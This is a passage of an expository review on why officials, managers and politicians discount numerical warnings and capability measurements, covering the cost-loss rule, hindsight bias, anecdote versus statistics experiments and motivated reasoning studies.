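# How decision-makers discount quantitative warnings and capability measurements

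## What a quantitative warning is, and when doubting one is a mistake

People who run factories, hospitals, banks and governments regularly receive numbers that indicate danger: a failure rate, a death rate, an estimate of how high the sea could rise. Sometimes they act on the number, but often they set it aside. Usually nothing happens as a result, but occasionally a disaster follows. Psychologists, political scientists, accident investigators and, more recently, people who test AI systems have studied why decision-makers respond to such numbers less than they should. These groups use different words for much the same things, so a few definitions will help.

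A quantitative warning is a number or statistical estimate that points to a possible harm and goes to someone who can act on it. Suppose engineers tell a firm that its plant has a 1 in 100 chance of an earthquake in any given year. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, point out that this is about a 1 in 5 chance over the plant's 25-year life, and that managers are far more likely to take the risk seriously when it is stated that way. Both figures describe the same risk, so a manager who would pay for protection after hearing the second but not the first is making a mistake in one of the two cases, whether or not an earthquake comes.

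A capability measurement is a test result that shows what a system, weapon or organisation is able to do. If an AI model breaks into 40 of 100 practice networks, that result measures its ability even if nobody has ever used the model against a real network. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, like these practice networks, that testers use to score and compare AI models. A capability measurement is a quantitative warning when the ability could do harm and the result goes to someone who can act on it. It is a less direct warning than the earthquake figure because the chance of harm also depends on who would use the ability and what obstacles they would face.

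Discounting means giving a warning less weight, in belief or in action, than its reliability and the stakes justify. Suppose a doctor sees a positive screening result for a rare cancer, thinks "probably nothing", and skips a cheap follow-up scan. The doctor may well be right that it's probably nothing, but skipping the scan could still be a mistake. We can check by calculating whether the expected harm of missing a cancer outweighs the cost of the scan.

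### Belief and action come apart

Imagine a company with 1,000 boilers, 2% of which have a crack that will burst them. That 2% is the base rate: how common the danger is before anyone takes the warning into account. An indicator catches 90% of the cracked boilers and also goes off for 10% of the sound ones. Of the 20 cracked boilers, then, 18 set off the indicator, and so do 98 of the 980 sound ones. That makes 116 alarms, 18 of them real, and the chance that a boiler with an alarm is cracked is 18/116, or 15.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any base rate s, hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

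P(danger given alarm) = sH / (sH + (1 − s)F) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 0.155

A manager who hears the alarm and thinks the boiler is probably sound is therefore right about five times in six. But if replacing the boiler costs C and prevents a loss L, leaving it alone costs 0.155 × L on average, so replacement pays whenever L is more than about 6.44 times C (116/18). If replacement costs $10,000 and an explosion costs $100,000, doing nothing costs $15,500 on average, so ignoring the alarm is a mistake even though the boiler is probably sound.

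Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss rule, and Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* states it for the same ratio: a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The rule also shows when to ignore an alarm. If L is only five times C, the company should carry on despite the boiler alarm. When the indicator is silent, 2 boilers in 884 are still cracked, so if L is more than 442 times C, the company should replace every boiler without consulting the indicator. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives both limits in general form. The right response also depends on the base rate. If the cracks had affected 1 boiler in 10,000, the same alarm would have raised the chance of danger to only about 1 in 1,100, and most managers could reasonably have ignored it.

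Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd. Six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each when they run up the hill, and a wolf would take perhaps three sheep at $200, so C/L is 0.1 and the boy ought to shout if he thinks there is a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false alarms without anyone having made an error. The villagers gave up at about 67%. (The phrase "false alarm rate" causes trouble here. Roulston and Smith mean the share of alarms that nothing follows, which for the boilers is 84.5%. Stephenson means the share of safe cases that set off an alarm, which for the boilers is 10%. A critic of a warning system can pick whichever sounds worse.)

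Roulston and Smith also ask what forecasters should do about people like the villagers. Suppose that more people obey warnings when forecasters reserve them for likelier events. In the simplest version of their model, with precautions very cheap relative to the loss, the best threshold for issuing a warning is a 58% probability, where the plain cost-loss rule would put it close to zero. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. So besides leading people to ignore the warnings they get, discounting gives forecasters a reason to withhold less certain ones. Roulston and Smith prefer to publish the probability, so that people can apply their own costs and losses instead of depending on the forecaster's guess about them, as they must with a yes-or-no alarm.

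The rule minimises average losses, which is not what everyone needs. Stephenson considers a hazard that occurs on 1 day in 30, with C/L again at a tenth and an imperfect forecasting system whose sensitivity the user can adjust. Average losses are lowest when the system issues warnings on 8% of safe days. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a ruinous month should increase the sensitivity until it issues warnings on 23% of safe days. Where a single loss could bankrupt a firm or kill people, much of what looks like overreaction is defensible.

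Several of the rule's assumptions often fail in practice. A precaution may prevent only half the loss, which doubles the threshold. The base rate may be unknown, and for something that has never happened there may be no sensible way to calculate one. C and L may also fall on different people. Kunreuther and colleagues observe that firms pollute and builders cut corners partly because others are likely to bear the consequences. A manager who counts only the company's share of the loss can follow the rule and still discount the warning, judged by the loss to everyone at risk. Even so, under the rule a person who dismisses a number has to say whether they reject the probability, the size of the loss or the worth of the precaution.

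### Three points of failure

A warning can fail because the decision-maker never receives the number, receives it but does not believe it, or believes it but does nothing. In *Warning about War*, a comparison of warnings before four conflicts, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) use nearly the same division when they ask what it takes for warnings to be "listened to, believed and acted upon".

The boiler example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an explosion would cost 20 times as much as a replacement. If a supervisor doesn't pass on the inspector's reading, the manager still thinks the risk is 2% and is right, on that information, to leave the boiler running. The supervisor is at fault. If the manager sees the reading but still thinks the risk is 2%, the failure is one of belief. The manager may have a reason to doubt the reading, such as an indicator with a bad record or an inspector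 who stands to gain from replacements. If the manager accepts the 15.5% figure and still leaves the boiler alone, a better indicator would change nothing. The obstacle might be this year's budget, or that nobody's job includes shutting a boiler down.

In real cases, it can be hard to separate failing to notice a problem from failing to act on it. Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making at Harvard, once came under pressure to change his testimony as an expert witness. He realised that he might have witnessed tampering and should have acted only six weeks later, when he read that another expert had faced the same pressure. Asked whether people in his position fail to notice or notice and fail to act, he told the Harvard Gazette, in *Missed opportunities* (2014), that the answer is "often somewhere in the middle". According to West's summary in *Best In Brief*, Bazerman and Michael Watkins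 use the slightly different categories of recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. This usefully separates two kinds of inaction, since a leader may rank a danger below other business, or may rank it high and fail to get anyone to act.

Experts who warn officials can also stop too early. According to *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020), many are content to be heard and understood and do not press for action. Officials get warnings from all sides, usually with a request for money, and have learned to look for the warner's own interest in the claim. This suspicion is partly justified, since officials who assumed every source was honest would overrate some alarms, but they will also discount some good warnings if they treat every source as a lobbyist.

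### Why the historical record misleads

Measuring discounting by collecting disasters and checking whether someone had warned of them can make warnings look more reliable than they were, because it leaves out the warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose a historian does this for the boilers, in a year when the company replaced none. Twenty burst, and 18 of those had set off the indicator, so the historian reports that managers had ignored a warning in 90% of the disasters. This is true, but a reader may think it means that a boiler had a 90% chance of bursting after an alarm. The chance was 15.5%, because there were another 98 alarms that no burst followed, and nobody wrote about those.

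This is selection on the outcome, which can change a study's conclusion as well as exaggerate it. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that had looked only at cases with the outcome of interest. All three conclusions changed when she used cases chosen without regard to the outcome. Studies of warning are especially prone to this problem because failures attract authors. Burkett (2017), reviewing *Constructing Cassandra* and a similar book for a CIA journal, called works that dissect intelligence failures a "growing cottage industry".

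A history built from explosions also leaves out the warnings that worked. A warning is a false alarm only if no harm would have followed even without precautions. If the company had replaced all 116 boilers, none would have burst, and no one could have told the 18 correct warnings from the 98 false ones without cutting the old boilers open. Because the history omits both successful and false warnings, it cannot show whether leaders ignore most warnings or heed most of them.

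King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) recounts that Meyer kept encountering the claim that leaders had disregarded good early warnings of disasters such as the Rwandan genocide, and wondered whether writers had exaggerated the quality of those warnings. His research team concluded that they often had. This is consistent with officials' complaints about a flood of warnings. Warnings of every sort were plentiful, but clear warnings of what later happened were rarer than they seem in hindsight.

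They look plentiful in retrospect partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes without being told which had occurred. For four other groups, the account ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred, a different one for each group, so most of these students learned something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. English-speaking students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability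 of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more probable when they were told it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the outcome also changed how relevant the evidence seemed. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage to the outcome on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 when students were told no outcome, 5.78 when they were told the British had won, and 4.11 when they were told the Gurkas had won. A memo that looks like an obvious warning in an inquiry report may likewise have seemed less important before the outcome was known.

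The students may have been learning from the result, which would justify some of this shift. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. If the first four draws are two reds and two blues and the fifth is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that blue had been likelier than it seemed. In Fischhoff's second experiment, students who had been told an outcome had to answer as they would have without knowing it. In his third, they had to guess the answers of students who did not know it. Learning from the result would not justify a shift in either experiment, yet the shift hardly shrank, to 9.2 and 8.7 points. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked people to predict what would come of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the USSR, and later to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the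 events they believed had happened.

Attempts to replicate the vignette experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations between the groups). In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) ran the second experiment on 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other, from 2024, has the same extension on depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so it may not be independent. Hindsight bias also has support beyond this design, and its existence is much more certain than its size in any given case. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count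 more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in settings that include medical diagnosis and terrorist attacks.

But a moderate bias is enough to make a verdict wrong. In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling readers the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. If an inquiry doubles the odds for the boiler alarm in the same way, 15.5% becomes about 26%, and the loss at which acting becomes worthwhile falls from 6.4 times C to 3.8. A manager who faced a loss of five times C, and rightly left the boiler alone, would look negligent to an inquiry that tried to be fair. Telling the inquiry about the bias would probably not help. Fischhoff (2025) reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that such warnings have no discernible effect, but thinks that helping people to reconstruct the earlier point of view might.

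### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments avoid both problems, because the experimenter sets the warning's reliability and assigns it at random. They can measure precisely how far a response falls short, but the participants usually have little at stake. Experiments on serving politicians and officials involve people more like the decision-makers of interest, but the decisions are still mostly hypothetical. Formal models of organisations can show that a warning could get lost among careful people with ordinary incentives, but not how often this happens.

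Accident inquiries, such as the one into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, are the best source for tracing how a single number passed from person to person, because they can obtain memos and question witnesses. But they begin after a disaster, when everyone involved knows the outcome. Archives of intelligence and epidemic warnings also hold some of the false alarms, if the files survive and someone looks for them. Routine monitoring of hospital death rates or bank losses comes closest to a complete record of warnings, because it produces figures whether or not anything goes wrong. However, a high death rate may reflect sicker patients, so it can be unclear whether there was a real problem to act on.

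For AI, the record covers only a few years. It is better evidence of what companies and governments did after a measurement than of what would have happened had they acted differently, and people still dispute how much one can infer about danger from a benchmark score. Researchers can test a remedy by comparing how people respond to warnings with and without a change in presentation. The change succeeds only if it increases action on good warnings more than on bad ones, so the test has to include both.

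## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh numbers

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured how much statistics and stories change people's beliefs, both immediately and a day later. They told 985 people about three imaginary products, each with a set of good and bad reviews, and asked how likely it was that a randomly chosen review would be positive. With no other information, the right answer was 50%. For one product, participants then saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly chosen reviews were positive. For another, they read a story, which was one randomly chosen review with six or seven sentences describing what had happened. In one story, a diner called Justin had stale fish and a rude waiter, and decided never to go back. For the third product, participants received no further information. More accurate answers gave them a better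 chance of winning $30.

These two examples contain about the same amount of information. Every share of positive reviews was equally likely at the start, so after k positive reviews out of n, Bayes' rule puts the chance that another review is positive at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Four out of 13 gives 5/15, and Justin's one bad review gives 1/3. Either should lower the estimate by about 17 points. (Justin's details might justify a little more, since other diners probably had the same waiter.)

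On the first day, statistics moved people's beliefs by 20.6 percentage points on average, close to the 22.0 implied by Bayes' rule, and stories moved them by 18.3. A day later, the effect had fallen to 5.6 points for statistics and 12.3 for stories. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports the decline as 73% for statistics and 32% for stories. Participants thus discounted the statistics mainly after the first day, and anyone who questioned them only on the second day might have concluded that they had never believed the statistics.

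Most of them had forgotten. On the second day, people correctly recalled what kind of information they had seen, and whether it was good or bad, for 61% of the stories and 27% of the statistics. Only 7% could give the actual figures. Among people who remembered, statistics kept about as much influence as stories. Graeber and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference, since review counts are easier to confuse with one another than distinctive details like Justin's fish. Consistent with this, the gap between stories and statistics widened as the researchers increased the number of products from one to three to six. When they asked people to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic, the first-day response stayed the same, but more of it lasted to the second day. Emotion seems to have mattered less, since people still recalled 49% of the stories whose details were neutral.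 Negative statistics faded faster than positive ones, which is discouraging for warnings.

The gap persisted when the team changed the number and type of other items that people had to remember, and when it paid them for accurate recall. But the experiment measures unaided memory. The team excluded anyone who admitted to writing the information down, whereas a manager with a report on file can look the number up. The result applies best to a figure that someone hears in a briefing and never looks up, or that arrives among dozens of similar figures. In a policy brief, also called *Stories, statistics, and memory* (2023), the same three economists advise presenting statistics close to the moment when the audience will act, and using stories when there will be a delay.

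Information without a story is also easier to discard when it turns out to be wrong. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, gave 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, sometimes with a story attached, and later revealed that some of the verdicts concerned a different company. Participants should then have ignored those verdicts, but the ones with stories still moved beliefs by 4.2 points, and the ones without by about 1. A single verdict is hardly a statistic, so this is only indirect evidence about numerical warnings. It suggests that an opponent who casts doubt on a bare figure may remove its influence more completely than one who casts doubt on an anecdote.

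### Do people need a victim with a face?

A more familiar explanation is that numbers fail to move people emotionally. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for a short survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture of a little girl and a few lines about her. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the facts and $2.83 after reading about the girl. Others first read a short note explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The note barely changed the average donation after the facts, which was $1.26, but cut the average after the girl's story by about half, to $1.36.

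Small and colleagues' experiment shows that people are inconsistent, but not whether $1.17 is too little or $2.83 too much, because nobody knows the right amount to give. Small and colleagues are therefore careful not to conclude that people undervalue statistical lives. The experiment is weaker evidence of discounting than the review experiment, which had a correct answer.

Later work has also cast doubt on the effect itself. The replication atlas entry for the paper, FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, lists a single attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure. In the original experiment, whether the victim was identifiable explained about 6% of the variation in donations that the experiment's other factors did not explain. In the replication it explained none, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3%. Maier and colleagues also pooled the earlier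 experiments, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and got an average effect close to zero. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a critique of the statistical method they used, argues that it can shrink real effects towards zero. This makes the pooled estimate less decisive than it looks, but it does not affect the direct replication, which does not depend on that method.

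Other results are mixed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between appeals about one person and appeals about many. In several studies in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a child's picture stirred stronger emotions but did not make people willing to give more. However, Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people who had been put in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, while people put in a good mood did not. An effect may exist in some conditions, but it is too unreliable to explain why, say, a hospital board ignored a death rate.

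Charity also differs from danger because people judging a danger may be judging a threat to themselves. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, combined 61 papers that compared the persuasive power of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, as with a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, had nothing to do with health or affected someone else. This suggests that statistics are at a disadvantage in warnings of disaster, though many such warnings combine conditions that favor anecdotes with conditions that favor statistics. An explosion at a plant, for example, is a severe threat, but mostly to people other than the executive who reads the report.

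*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of this kind on AI, led by Tabi Ward. Her team wrote stories about deepfakes, harmful chatbots, biased facial recognition and the design of chemical weapons, each in two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the US, UK and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Every story raised concern, and those about individuals raised it slightly more than those with statistics (by 0.06 on the team's measure, p = 0.016).

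The team attributes most of this difference to vividness, but the post is inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. The text describes the stories about individuals as more vivid, while a figure caption describes them as less vivid. The caption is probably wrong. The team coded individual stories as 1 and statistical ones as 2, and estimated a negative effect through vividness, which fits if statistical stories were less vivid and vividness raises concern. If the caption were right, vividness would have to lower concern. The study measured concern only minutes after reading, and more concern isn't necessarily more accurate. The most effective story was about a future nerve agent attack.

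### Good news and bad news

People may resist a warning because it is bad news. This would be motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to favour a conclusion one already wants. In the usual test, researchers ask people how likely they are to suffer each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery, then tell them how common each one is and ask again. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) cites many studies in which people changed their estimates more when their first guess was above the true rate than when it was below it.

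Garrett and Sharot were replying to Shah and colleagues, who doubted that this was a bias at all. Shah and colleagues objected, among other things, that researchers could mistake good news for bad. Suppose a woman thinks the risk of robbery is 40% for people like her but only 10% for herself, because she lives on a quiet street. She then learns that the risk for people like her is really 30%. The researchers would count this as bad news because 30% is more than 10%, but for her it is good news, and she could sensibly lower her estimate of her own risk. Garrett and Sharot accept that this can happen but point to two earlier studies that asked people for both estimates. Few cases were misclassified, and the asymmetry remained after the researchers corrected them.

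Shah and colleagues also tried pleasant events and found that people responded more to bad news, which would make optimism an unlikely explanation for the original result. Garrett and Sharot attribute the reversal to the choice of events. If an event has a true rate of 20% and people always move halfway from their guess to the truth, someone who guessed 60% comes down by 20 points, while someone who guessed 10% goes up by only 5. The larger move is a response to good news if the event is a robbery and to bad news if it is a pleasant surprise, so the same people look optimistic in the first case and pessimistic in the second. In 1,000 simulated experiments with mostly rare events, people who updated at random always appeared biased, in opposite directions for pleasant and unpleasant events. When Garrett and Sharot ran a new experiment with events whose rates centred on 50%, people responded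 more to good news for both kinds of event.

The same arithmetic could produce false signs of optimism in studies of misfortunes, because serious misfortunes are mostly rare. Garrett and Sharot say that the earlier studies either avoided the problem or corrected for it. Barron's *Belief updating* uses a cleaner design that avoids real-life events altogether. A computer picked one of two urns, one with 5 blue balls and 3 red, the other with 5 red and 3 blue. Participants knew how likely each urn was to be picked. They watched five draws with replacement and, after each, stated the probability that a particular urn had been picked. For some participants, one urn carried a larger bonus, so one colour of ball was good news and the other was bad.

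Under Bayes' rule, a red ball should cut the probability of the mostly blue urn from 50% to 37.5%, regardless of the bonus. Someone who gave this bad news half its proper weight (on the log-odds scale that Barron uses) would lower it only to about 44%. Barron found no asymmetry between responses to good and bad news. Individuals varied a great deal, but average beliefs were close to Bayes' rule, and no sizeable group consistently favoured good news. He calls the results of the wider literature "highly heterogeneous", with some experiments finding a stronger response to good news, some to bad news, and some no difference.

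These experiments do not support a general rule that people discount bad news. They do not rule out that people discount bad news about themselves, such as their intelligence or health, because a coloured ball has no bearing on self-image. A manager who receives the failure rate of a department they built has both money and pride at stake, so it is hard to say which group of experiments applies.

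### Where the number is heading

Someone who remembers a number and accepts it without bias can still misjudge what it will be by the time it matters. Suppose a quantity has just gone from 1 to 2 in seven months. If it keeps doubling at that pace, it passes 4, 8 and 16 and reaches 32 after 28 more months. If it keeps adding 1 every seven months, it reaches 6. With t as the number of months from now, the two paths are:

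doubling: 2 × 2^(t/7)

straight line: 2 + t/7

If the quantity becomes dangerous at 16, doubling reaches that level in 21 months and straight-line growth in 98. A manager who assumes straight-line growth therefore expects to have about eight years to prepare when there may be less than two. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed in 1975 that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, an error now known as exponential growth bias.

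Forecasting straight-line growth is an error only if there is reason to expect doubling, and two readings are not enough to establish that. Seven months later the quantity would be 4 if it doubled and 3 if it grew in a straight line, and a rough measurement might not distinguish the two. Many things that grow exponentially also slow down, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect. But a manager doesn't have to be sure of doubling to take it seriously. If doubling has a 20% chance and the straight line 80%, the expected level after 28 months is 11.2 (0.2 × 32 + 0.8 × 6), nearly twice the straight-line forecast.

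### When people give numbers too much weight

Numbers can also have too much influence. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) found in 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people that participants gave more weight to information when it appeared as a number. In one experiment, 1,000 participants chose between Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and had five stars, and Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and had three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, each worth $100. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. Hotel Luxe won 51.6% of the choices when the ratings were numbers and 33.0% when the prices were.

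Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. They found it again when people picked job candidates for a cash bonus and when people gave real money to charity. They attribute it to how easily numbers can be compared, since anyone can see which of two is larger and by how much. The effect was weaker when the numbers were harder to process and among people who felt less comfortable with numbers. They also tested whether people take a number as a sign that something is important. In a choice between restaurants, about three quarters of participants rated cost as more important than travel time, whichever of the two appeared as a number.

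The effect can also appear when people see only one option. In an experiment reported in the supplementary materials for *Does counting change what counts?*, each participant saw one hotel and decided whether to book it. For Luxe, 72.4% said yes when the rating was given as a number, and 40.2% when the price was. For Milton, it made no significant difference which of the two was a number. Participants knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could tell that 5.0 was the highest possible rating.

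Numbers can also influence people when they carry no information. In a typical anchoring experiment, people first compare a quantity with an arbitrary number and then estimate the quantity, and their estimates drift towards the arbitrary number. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 measurements of this effect. The average effect was large, at 0.825 standard deviations, and remained large after a correction for publication bias. A general indifference to numbers therefore can't explain why people neglect warnings.

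The two sets of results fit together if people give a number more weight when they can see it as they decide and know what a high value looks like. Both conditions held for Chang's participants. In another of the hotel experiments, participants recalled the numbers 93.3% of the time and the symbols 91.7% of the time, so numbers were no harder to remember over a few minutes. Graeber's participants had to remember their statistic overnight. On the second condition, Small and colleagues point out that a count of lives has no natural scale, while a proportion runs from 0 to 100%. Ten deaths in a village of 200 alarm people far more than ten in a country of millions.

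If a manager has to choose between two makes of boiler, one with a 1% rate of cracks and the other with 2%, the second is twice as bad, and that may well outweigh a written description of how easy each is to repair. If the same manager reads in a quarterly report that 2% of the company's boilers are cracked, there is no second figure to show whether 2% is high, and no decision to make that day. The manager may have forgotten the figure by the next budget meeting. This account combines findings from separate experiments, none of which varied both the delay before the decision and the basis for comparison.

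Quantification fixation could itself lead people at that budget meeting to discount the danger. The cost of new boilers will appear as a dollar figure, while the danger may appear as "a serious risk of failure". If people behave as they did with the hotels, they will give the cost too much weight. Chang and colleagues did not test a choice between paying for a precaution and risking a disaster. Their closest test was a choice between two cars, one in better condition and the other safer. People gave safety less weight when it appeared as a bar on a graph and condition appeared as a number.

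## Experiments with politicians, officials and managers

Several research teams have tested how politicians, officials and managers handle numbers, though mostly with invented data. These decision-makers might do better than most volunteers because they see a lot of numbers and have to answer for the results, or worse because they are more likely to have opinions to defend.

### Danish councillors

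In November 2014, researchers invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark to take a survey, and 954 did. Some saw a table of how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and were asked which performed better. The table gave only counts, so the councillors had to work out that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

Some councillors saw the schools labelled only A and B, while others were told that one was public and the other private. The researchers had already asked each councillor how much public work should go to private suppliers, an issue on which Danish politicians disagree. They also ran a parallel experiment on road maintenance.

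With neutral labels, 73–77% of councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. With the public and private labels, the researchers estimate that 84–98% of councillors answered correctly when the figures favoured the side they strongly supported, but only 38–61% did when the figures went against it. These estimates are for councillors at the two ends of the scale of opinion, but about a quarter of all councillors gave the most pro-public answers possible. Three of the four comparisons behind these ranges were statistically significant.

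Guessing at random would have picked the better school half the time, so haste or poor arithmetic alone would not explain a group's score of 38%. The researchers think motivated reasoning is the most likely cause, but they discuss others. A councillor with good reason to think public schools are better might sensibly doubt a single table that suggests otherwise, which would be consistent with Bayes' rule. Because the instructions were to judge only from the figures shown, this would still be an error, but a much more reasonable one. Alternatively, councillors may have used the labels to avoid doing the arithmetic.

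A third experiment counts against the Bayesian explanation. Councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using results for one, three or five types of injury. For every type, one centre succeeded with about 83% of patients and the other with about 75%, so more results should have pulled everyone towards the right answer. But when the private centre was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the result and those who disliked it grew from 28 percentage points with one type of injury to 50 points with five. The share answering correctly rose from 77% to 92% among those who liked the result, while the extra results did almost nothing for the rest. When the public centre was better, the gap grew by about as much, but the increase was not statistically significant.

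More results also required more arithmetic, so councillors may have been overloaded and relied on what they already thought. Because the researchers kept the difference between the centres constant, the experiment can't show whether a larger difference would have persuaded the doubters.

A sample of 1,006 ordinary Danes showed biases of about the same size. The urn experiment found no such resistance to bad news, but a coloured ball doesn't contradict a councillor's politics the way a high failure rate at a service they fought to privatise does.

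### Officials who run development programmes

The Danish councillors only had to pick the better supplier, so their answers don't show how far the figures moved their beliefs. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured this among people who work on aid programmes. They recruited 400 participants, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Only about a third of eligible workshop attendees took part (31%, or 37% including later interviews), mainly because interviewers could work only during the breaks.

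Participants estimated how many percentage points a programme would add to school enrolment, and spread probabilities over the possible results to show how sure they were. They then saw the results of two imaginary studies and estimated again. Under Bayes' rule, each result should move the estimate like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = V(old) / (V(old) + V(study))

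V is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study with the same variance finds a gain of 1 point. Then k is 0.5, and the official should now expect a gain of 2 points. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 12, k is 0.25 and the official should expect a gain of 2.5 points.

Vivalt and Coville tested for two departures from this rule. The first, asymmetric optimism, means revising an estimate more after good news than after equally bad news. They showed each participant a result two points better or two points worse than that person had expected, and compared the values of k. The second, variance neglect, means paying too little attention to a study's precision. They varied the width of the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with a study's data, and checked whether k changed as much as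 it should.

They found asymmetric optimism in most versions of the analysis. When they excluded only extreme answers, k was 0.17 higher after good news than after bad news. When they kept only answers with k between 0 and 1, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. Only 55% of answers fell in that range. In the rest, people either moved away from the evidence or overshot it. The median policymaker behaved as if each result were 0.52 points better than it was. For the official in the example, a result of 1 would then lower the estimate by 0.74 points, from 3 to 2.26, and a result of 5 would raise it by 1.26 points, from 3 to 4.26.

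The evidence for variance neglect is weaker, since the test was significant in only one of three versions. Vivalt and Coville estimate the size of the bias by adding a constant, λ, to V(study). The median λ was −0.99, so participants treated studies as more precise than they were. With λ at −1, k in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.57 for the precise study and from 0.25 to 0.27 for the imprecise one. The gap between the two values widens, as if the official were paying more attention to precision, so this is a general overconfidence in evidence and not quite the bias the test is meant to detect.

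The paper's finding that participants' 95% credible intervals were 31% narrower than they should have been depends on this estimate. A 95% credible interval is the range in which someone is 95% sure the truth lies. In the paper's simulation, a typical participant who sees six studies ends up with an interval 2.2 points wide, compared with 3.2 under Bayes' rule, and expects a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1. Vivalt and Coville warn against relying too heavily on these numbers.

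Participants did respond to uncertainty when they had money to allocate. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a small sum between cash transfers to families, school meals and further research, knowing that the team would carry out one person's choice. They allocated 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers when the studies had wide confidence intervals.

Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of their estimates, though they knew less about the programmes. Taken together, their expectations resembled the results of 36 real studies, so their optimism wasn't obviously wrong. But each policymaker was too certain, and people who are already certain change their estimates less in response to a warning. The three groups did not differ significantly in either bias.

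Confidence intervals may be hard to read. In a follow-up with 877 online workers instead of officials, Vivalt and Coville asked how many tokens people would pay to see a study before making a guess that could win them a bonus. Under Bayes' rule, the most precise study on offer was worth 39.8 tokens on average and the least precise 4.9. People offered 22.4 and 17.4 tokens for these studies when they saw 95% confidence intervals, and 25.9 and 14.6 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also paid more for a study when it came with a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, although both describe the same result. People understood sample sizes better, but still responded to them much less than Bayes' rule implies they should have.

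Insensitivity to precision would harm decisions about danger, because an official who treats a death rate based on 40 patients much like one based on 4,000 gives the first too much weight and the second too little.

### Numbers and words in national security

Some agencies avoid giving numbers. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. A common worry is that a precise figure makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to gamble on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 students at two US military colleges, most of them lieutenant colonels, colonels or the naval equivalent. The colleges handed out the surveys, and more than 95% of the students responded.

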